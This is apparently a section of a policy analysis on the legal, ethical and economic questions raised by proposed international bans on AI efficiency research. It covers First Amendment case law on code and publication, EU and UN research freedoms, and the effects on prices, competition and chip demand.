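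The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026, makes it harder for the government to describe speech as conduct. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* reports that lower courts upheld the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny because the law discriminated between views expressed in talk therapy.

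A ban on efficiency research would not plainly favour one side of a debate. But a court could well see it as discriminating between two answers to the same question if it let researchers publish evidence that a method fails but not evidence that it works. At the least, Congress could not avoid the First Amendment by calling a lecture or a consultation "AI development".

### When code counts as speech

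Training methods are often written as computer code, which can both explain an idea to people and make a machine do something. In *Bernstein*, a professor challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code (the human-readable version) of his encryption program. A divided appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers used source code to express ideas and check one another's work. The court then withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision is not binding anywhere.

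*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more authority. Junger, also a professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan and two other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This is still the law in those states. However, the court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny, under which the government could defend the rules by pointing to what the code does.

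The following year, another appeals court applied the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* and upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can communicate through code, but found that the ban targeted the code's ability to unlock DVDs.

The Third Circuit's decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) is less favourable to publishers. Defense Distributed offers files for making guns on a 3D printer, and a 2018 New Jersey law made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. The judges held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use is expressive, and they compared purely functional code to a car engine. The company lost because it had not said enough about what its various files were or how people used them to communicate.

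The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, differs from the Sixth Circuit, which presumes that all source code is protected. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether communicative code is covered "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court had not decided by early December whether to hear the case.

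Mark and Scher apply the older cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody communicates by reading billions of numbers. To support the point about weights, they say the judges in *Bernstein* denied protection to object code, though according to the Third Circuit those judges expressed no opinion on it. Still, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue in *Securing the Weights* that weights are functional and that distributing them is conduct.

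According to Lawfare, a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on published weights. A ban on efficiency research would mainly concern algorithms, which have a stronger claim to free speech protection than weights do.

### Vague laws

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if officials can enforce it largely as they please. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to print a gun was vague in this sense. The Third Circuit rejected the argument. The law covers specific kinds of digital instructions, and a jury can decide as a question of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. A law is not vague just because some cases are hard to decide, as long as it is clear what the prosecution has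 to prove.

A ban on methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed would be much easier to challenge in court, because a jury would have no figure to apply. A numerical limit or a list of approved techniques would solve this. The wording in the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers any improvement, which is clearer but would restrict far more speech.

Courts are especially strict about vague rules for universities. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down New York laws that let the state dismiss teachers for "seditious" words, partly because teachers could not know what they were allowed to say. The Court called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment.

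### Experiments, papers, lessons and money

No American court has ruled on a ban on AI research, so any application of these principles is a prediction.

| What the law would forbid | Likely test | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Running training experiments | Ordinary rules for conduct, or intermediate scrutiny | Probably lawful, especially if the rule depends on the amount of computation |
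| Publishing a method | Presumption against prior restraints, or strict scrutiny | Probably unlawful, with rare exceptions |
| Teaching a method | Strict scrutiny | Probably unlawful, except for knowingly helping a violator |
| Funding restricted research | Few limits on public funds; private funds depend on what they pay for | Mostly lawful |

The Third Circuit's reasoning suggests that the First Amendment does not protect code used only to operate a machine, which would include code used only to carry out a training run. The compute cap and the list of approved techniques for large runs would therefore be fairly likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Even if a court found that an experiment was partly expressive, the government could rely on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under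 that decision, a law may restrict conduct that also expresses something if the law serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than necessary.

A ban on small experiments would be harder to defend under that test. The government would object to a run on eight chips mainly because of what the researcher might learn from it and tell others. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information are both speech. Some legal scholars have argued since the 1970s that the First Amendment should protect experiments, though the Court has never recognised a general right to carry them out. A careful law would punish people for running a specified kind of training, but not for working out an algorithm on paper.

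The American government would be most likely to lose in court over a ban on **publishing** methods. Suppose a paper describes a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5. If efficiency already improves threefold a year, this paper alone would make a fixed compute cap fail about 4.4 months sooner. That harm is real but neither immediate nor certain, since somebody would first have to use the method in a training run. Hundreds of papers together would do much more harm, but a court asked to block one paper would consider the harm from that paper.

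The agreement's inspections would further weaken the government's case, because a judge would ask why it needed to suppress a paper if inspectors could stop people from using the method in large runs. The government's case would be strongest against a method that inspectors couldn't catch, such as a way to train a dangerous model on a few gaming graphics cards. If there were strong evidence that the method worked, a judge might block publication, as one did with the hydrogen bomb article.

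Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish restricted work. This would avoid the special presumption against prior restraints, but the law would still be content-based. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors often avoid leak cases because the evidence can reveal more secrets. Similarly, to convict someone of publishing a dangerous training method, prosecutors might have to prove in open court that it works.

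Mark and Scher also suggest that company research might receive less protection than university research. This is doubtful for published papers. The Supreme Court gives weaker protection to "commercial speech", but that category mainly covers advertising. Companies would have a weaker claim to academic freedom but would keep their ordinary right to speak.

A ban on teaching would cover university courses, textbooks and perhaps online tutorials, and *Keyishian* and *Chiles* both suggest that courts would reject it. A narrower law could be modeled on an existing explosives law, which makes it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. Congress could similarly forbid teaching a training method to someone the teacher knows is planning an illegal training run. Such a law would not restrict ordinary courses, but it would also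 not stop most of the spread of knowledge.

Governments have the most freedom to restrict research when they are funding it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning on the condition that the funded projects did not advise on abortion. The government could likewise refuse grants for efficiency research, but it could not normally use a grant to control what a university does with other money. The Court confirmed this limit in 2013, when it struck down a condition that required AIDS charities to declare their opposition to prostitution. Congress could forbid private donors from paying for illegal experiments, but a ban on paying someone to write a paper would restrict speech almost as directly as a ban on the paper.

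Rules that require researchers to report their work could also face legal challenges, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make people say. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and xAI sued to block it. According to LawAI, a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Confidential reports to inspectors are probably easier to justify than public ones, since they don't force developers to speak to the public.

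The law is even less settled when AI systems do the research. Mark and Scher think that text a person produces with a model is that person's speech, but that the model has no speech rights of its own. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounts that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to say that a model's output is speech. The case then settled. An AI agent that runs thousands of experiments without publishing them looks more like a machine in operation than a speaker, so the government could probably restrict automated research more easily than papers written by people.

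### Europe, the United Nations covenant and China

Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that academic freedom be respected. Article 52 permits limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter itself prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. A European court would therefore not presume against a rule restricting publication as strongly as an American court would, but it would still ask whether a milder measure would be enough.

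The Charter also limits the agreements the European Union can make with other countries. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data violated the Charter, so the EU could not conclude it in that form. In 2020 the same court ruled that Hungary had violated academic freedom by imposing conditions that drove most of the Central European University's teaching out of the country. The EU's current AI law, the AI Act, exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research and development.

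Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Article 4 allows legal limits that are compatible with these rights and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant endorsed taking precautions against unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty, but warned against letting them hinder progress. China has ratified the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the country is not bound by it.

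Article 47 of China's constitution protects the freedom to do scientific research, but Article 51 prohibits citizens from using their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society. The national law on scientific progress, revised in 2021, likewise protects freedom of research but prohibits research that endangers national security or harms the public interest. Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws as unconstitutional, so a researcher would have no realistic way to challenge a ban in court.

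This difference could make an agreement harder to negotiate. If both governments agreed to ban publication, China could enforce its ban the next day, but an American judge might suspend the US ban within weeks. China might then accuse the United States of breaking the agreement. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the agreement on measures that American courts would probably uphold, such as limits on experiments, requirements that large training runs use approved techniques, and conditions on public funding.

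### The ethical case for free inquiry

One argument for free inquiry is that science works best when scientists govern themselves. In 1962, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Each watches the others and adds the piece that now fits, and he argued that no central authority could direct them as well. On this view, officials who ban topics would disrupt the process and usually know less than the researchers. The argument fits open university research better than research in AI companies, where managers choose the projects and competitors cannot see the results.

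Another argument is that nobody can foresee what research will be useful for. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory had no use in war. Number theory later became the basis of public-key cryptography, which protects online shopping and military messages. The example supports leaving researchers free to follow their curiosity, but it also shows that they cannot promise their work is harmless.

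The most serious objection to a ban on efficiency research is that it could prevent people from finding errors in the case for the ban. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can trust their beliefs only if others are free to disprove them. After 1948, the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories, which held back Soviet biology for more than a decade. The case for banning efficiency research rests on disputed estimates of how dangerous AI is and how fast methods improve. A researcher who suspected that few efficiency gains remained might be unable to prove it without running restricted experiments. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting independent researchers run such experiments under supervision and publish the overall results.

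Defenders of a ban reply that scientists have never had a right to put other people at risk. Researchers may not experiment on patients without consent, however much they might learn. Scientists have also restricted their own research, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. If advanced AI could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, people who never agreed to the risk have a strong claim to be protected from it.

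Most of these limits, however, apply to methods or materials. An ethics committee can stop a doctor from infecting patients, but it does not forbid anyone to study the disease by other means or publish the results. The Asilomar guidelines restricted certain experiments but left biologists free to think and write about genes. A ban on efficiency research would go further by prohibiting every means of finding an answer, including theoretical work with pencil and paper.

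There are exceptions, most of them concerning weapons. Before the United States had an atomic bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. Mark and Scher cite one such result, a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Withholding the result may therefore have slowed a dangerous programme, though Szilard and his colleagues did so voluntarily and the secret had to last only a few years.

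A later case had the opposite outcome. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Compliance was voluntary, even though a pandemic was possible. The board changed its advice after the researchers revised their papers, and both appeared in full in 2012.

The best ethical argument for restricting research on AI efficiency is that the usual compromise, leaving ideas free and controlling physical materials, may not work for AI. Governments can leave much of physics free because someone who learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. A better AI training method reduces the computing power needed, even for developers whom inspectors cannot find.

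This argument is strong for a method that would let people train dangerous models without any hardware that inspectors can monitor, but weak for the much more common methods that reduce the compute needed by 20% or 50%, because governments can respond to those by lowering the compute cap. A ban covering both would restrict a great deal of ordinary science to prevent a few exceptional discoveries, and its defenders would first need to explain why controls on experiments and large training runs were not enough.

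## What harm could the restrictions do?

A ban on efficiency research would keep AI more expensive than it would otherwise become, and it could protect the companies that already have the best methods. It could also lead researchers to work in secret, hamper safety work and give governments new powers over scientists. But without a ban, a compute limit may encourage research that weakens it, because better methods are more valuable when compute is scarce.

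### Higher prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast AI has become cheaper for users. They calculated what it cost to run various models on three standard tests, using the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

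| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models | Yearly fall in price, open models | Part due to algorithms (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| Software engineering problems | 4.7× | Too few models | No estimate |

To isolate the effect of algorithms, they used open models, because anyone can run these and competition should keep prices close to cost. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year. This left a roughly threefold yearly gain, which they credit to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms explain about 70% of the overall price fall for science questions and about half for mathematics.

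The threefold figure applies to the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, they found no clear algorithmic gain on the science questions. The software results are based on so few models that they are consistent with no fall in price.

If prices keep falling as fast as they recently have for open models on science questions, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $1 in three years. With better hardware alone, it would cost about $34. MIRI's November draft would restrict chip design too, so even that smaller saving could disappear. Customers would lose more under MIRI's earlier treaty, which also restricts research into cheaper ways of running existing models.

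Efficiency also affects who can use a model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full DeepSeek-V3 model can run on a server costing about $10,000, because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. A small university could afford that. The newest models are harder to afford, because the cost of running the top-scoring model has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Efficiency research has mostly given poorer institutions the capabilities that richer ones had a year or two earlier.

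Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones, and that a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh the loss. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a compute cap alone would contain it for long enough, has little reason to accept these losses.

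### Companies that already have good methods

A research ban could keep the leading companies ahead of newcomers. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement and is allowed to keep selling it, while a newcomer may use at most 10^24 FLOP to train a competitor. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the newcomer could match the older model in about 4.2 years. If the ban stopped all progress, the newcomer might never catch up, except by distilling the older model.

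Secret training methods could add to this advantage. In runs above 10^22 FLOP, a company could use a secret method only if the agreement's technical body put it on the approved list. If the body published the list in detail, newcomers would learn the method, but otherwise the company might remain the only one able to use it. In runs below 10^22 FLOP, the company could use the method without telling anyone.

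Open models would give newcomers some protection. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models were the best value at low and medium prices, though closed models had the highest scores. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official open models with 1,792 versions modified by other developers. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. MIRI's draft would still allow such modifications if they used known methods and less than 10^23 FLOP.

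Neither result shows how much of the leading companies' advantage comes from secret methods. Governments could reduce that advantage, and treat newcomers more fairly, by making companies license their methods to competitors. But more people would then know the methods, which would make it easier for someone to use them on hidden chips.

### Research that moves elsewhere

Researchers who could not do their work in a member country might move to one outside the agreement, or a government might hire them for a secret programme. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China kept to a joint halt but did not enforce it worldwide, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years.

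Some historical evidence supports this worry. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) concludes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and warns that restraint would let other countries overtake American AI companies. But four countries in over half a century is a slow spread, and a delay that long would satisfy most supporters of an AI agreement. Free Beacon also credits American protection, more than the treaty, for keeping US allies from building nuclear weapons, which suggests that governments would need to offer other countries something in return for joining.

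MIRI's draft offers members continued access to AI chips. It would cut off chip exports to non-members, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models remotely. These measures would make it hard for a non-member to train a powerful model, but would do less to stop it from finding better methods, since many of these take few chips to develop.

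Displaced research would also be harder for outsiders to follow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the American chip controls may have had a similar effect, leading Chinese owners to disclose less about their machines. Its database gained fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024, and its coverage stayed low, between 10% and 20% of China's estimated total. The controls therefore had no large measurable effect on what outsiders knew.

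Losing information about algorithms could be more serious. Most estimates of the pace of progress rely on published methods and models that anyone can test. If research continued only in secret, officials would have much less evidence for deciding how fast to lower the compute cap.

### Safety researchers

Safety researchers often train models and change how those models work, which brings them close to the boundary of restricted research. Neither of MIRI's texts exempts these researchers. People in neighbouring fields could also face interviews and checks on where they work. A cautious researcher might drop a useful experiment, or leave the field, even if officials would have approved the work. Nobody has measured how many would do so, because no government has tried such a ban.

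Independent testing could also suffer if efficiency stopped improving. Gundlach and colleagues report that running the software test on some models now costs thousands of dollars, which small academic groups struggle to afford. These costs have grown mainly because developers built larger models that reason for longer, and a compute cap would slow that growth. So testers would lose the savings from better methods but would have fewer expensive new models to test.

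The main reply is that safety researchers would have more time. In the earlier example, a ban that slowed progress extended the life of a compute cap from 4.2 to 11.4 years. Even if the ban cut safety researchers' yearly output by 30%, they would get nearly twice as much done before the cap failed. They would get less done than without the ban only if their yearly output fell by more than 63%. This calculation treats every year of work as equally useful, which is wrong if researchers learn much more from stronger models.

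Governments could avoid some of this harm with a clear exemption and a deadline. If they applied the earlier treaty's 30-day rule for medium-sized training runs to safety projects, researchers would not have to wait indefinitely. However, officials under time pressure might let through some work that mainly advanced capabilities.

### Powers that governments could abuse

To enforce a research ban, a government would need to know who the relevant researchers are, where they work and roughly what they are doing. It could use the same information to stop scientists from emigrating, or to threaten those who criticised it. A vague definition of restricted research would make this easier, because officials could nearly always find something suspicious in an AI researcher's work.

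Some of MIRI's suggestions would increase the danger. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence to everyone's detriment. They also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies that forbids passing on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. The rule is meant to protect privacy and secrets, but it can also keep information from oversight bodies, making it harder for them to discover that a government is misusing its powers.

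Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and the central control of AI infrastructure. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its developers could control it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. They think governments could limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency, and they note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

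This is a good reason to prefer some agreement to none if superintelligence is near, but a weaker reason to watch researchers. A compute cap alone would also prevent a company from building superintelligence for as long as the cap worked, and it would require much less monitoring of individuals. The extra years gained by watching researchers therefore have to justify the surveillance. Existing surveillance shows that governments can obtain such powers, but not that they would use them well.

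### Does a shortage of chips lead to better algorithms?

A company that wants a better model can normally buy more compute or look for better methods. If an agreement stops it from buying more compute, it has more reason to spend its money on finding better methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this as a possible side effect of export controls, using the phrase "constraints breeding creativity".

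DeepSeek is the usual example. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and NVIDIA designed the H800, a modified H100, to comply. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explain why the company chose its main methods.

| Method | What it saves | Reason that DeepSeek's engineers give |
|---|---|---|
| Sending each piece of text to at most four machines | Communication between machines | Slow links in the H800 |
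| Communicating and calculating at the same time | Waiting time | Slow links in the H800 |
| Mixture of experts | Computation | Cheaper training and use |
| Compressing what the model stores about earlier text | Memory | Models' need for memory grows faster than chips' capacity |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Memory and computation | Cheaper training |

The controls influenced how DeepSeek trained the model. H800 chips in the same machine exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek's engineers say the speed was reduced to comply with regulations, and that they adapted the model's design to it. Their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000.

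But the methods that DeepSeek ties to the controls save communication and waiting time, not operations. They would help someone with poor hardware but would not weaken a ceiling on FLOP. The methods that save operations have ordinary commercial explanations, and researchers had used one of them, mixture of experts, in language models since 2017. DeepSeek may have had motives that its engineers did not write down.

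DeepSeek's later papers are consistent with this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, when processing a million tokens (small pieces of text), its larger model needs only 27% as many operations per token as the previous model. The paper presents this as a way to handle long documents and long tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" and announces plans to use more training compute, which the company evidently still needed.

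*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, claiming that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by controls spent more on research, but these companies make chips, not AI models. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. His remark confirms that chips were scarce, but not that DeepSeek would have found fewer efficient methods if it had had more chips.

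The broadest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to efficiency. After October 2022, the number of such papers from China rose relative to the number from the United States. However, they compared numbers of papers rather than shares, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. Many of the search terms also concern running or adapting models, for example on phones, and have little to do with training. Not all Chinese researchers were short of chips, either. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that 30.4% of the language-processing papers involving China were in the top fifth for reported chip capacity, the highest share of any country.

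Scarcity probably leads developers to put some effort into using less of whatever is scarce, as DeepSeek's work on communication suggests. A ceiling on FLOP would make operations scarce for every developer at once, giving them all more reason to look for efficient algorithms. A severe chip shortage could cancel this effect by letting researchers run fewer experiments, but MIRI's draft would not cause one. Under a cap like MIRI's, the added incentive is a real argument for restricting research, though no one knows how large the effect would be.

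### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

More efficient AI does not necessarily use less electricity or fewer chips, because people use more of it when the price falls. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that each tenfold fall in the cost of AI increases its use more than tenfold.

Suppose that the use of AI is proportional to *p*^(−ε), where *p* is its price and ε measures how strongly users respond. If better methods cut the compute and the price of each task by a factor of *a*, use grows by *a*^ε and total compute changes by a factor of

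*a*^(ε − 1)

A tenfold efficiency gain raises total compute by 58% if ε is 1.2 and lowers it by 68% if ε is 0.5. *Photons = Tokens* argues for a value above 1 by analogy with the steam engine but does not measure it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a test stayed level or rose while the price of a given score fell, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. That is consistent with a strong response to lower prices, but they did not measure how much people use AI.

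Whether ε is above 1 matters for the environmental objection to a ban. Gundlach and colleagues cite experiments in which AI became 3.1 times as energy-efficient between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held constant. If ε is above 1, such gains increase total electricity use. A ban would then reduce electricity use, and the loss would be the additional work that AI could have done.

Under a binding limit on the number of chips, total compute cannot grow, so a tenfold gain in efficiency means ten times as much AI work from the same chips. MIRI's draft sets no such limit at first, but it would let the Executive Council restrict yearly chip production. The price of each task would then fall until people wanted all the extra work, and the value of an hour on one chip would change by a factor of

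*a*^(1 − 1/ε)

With a tenfold gain and an ε of 1.2, each chip becomes 47% more valuable. Owners would have more to gain from smuggling or hiding chips, and companies would press governments harder to raise the limit. With an ε of 0.5, each chip loses 90% of its value, and better methods would make the limit easier to accept.
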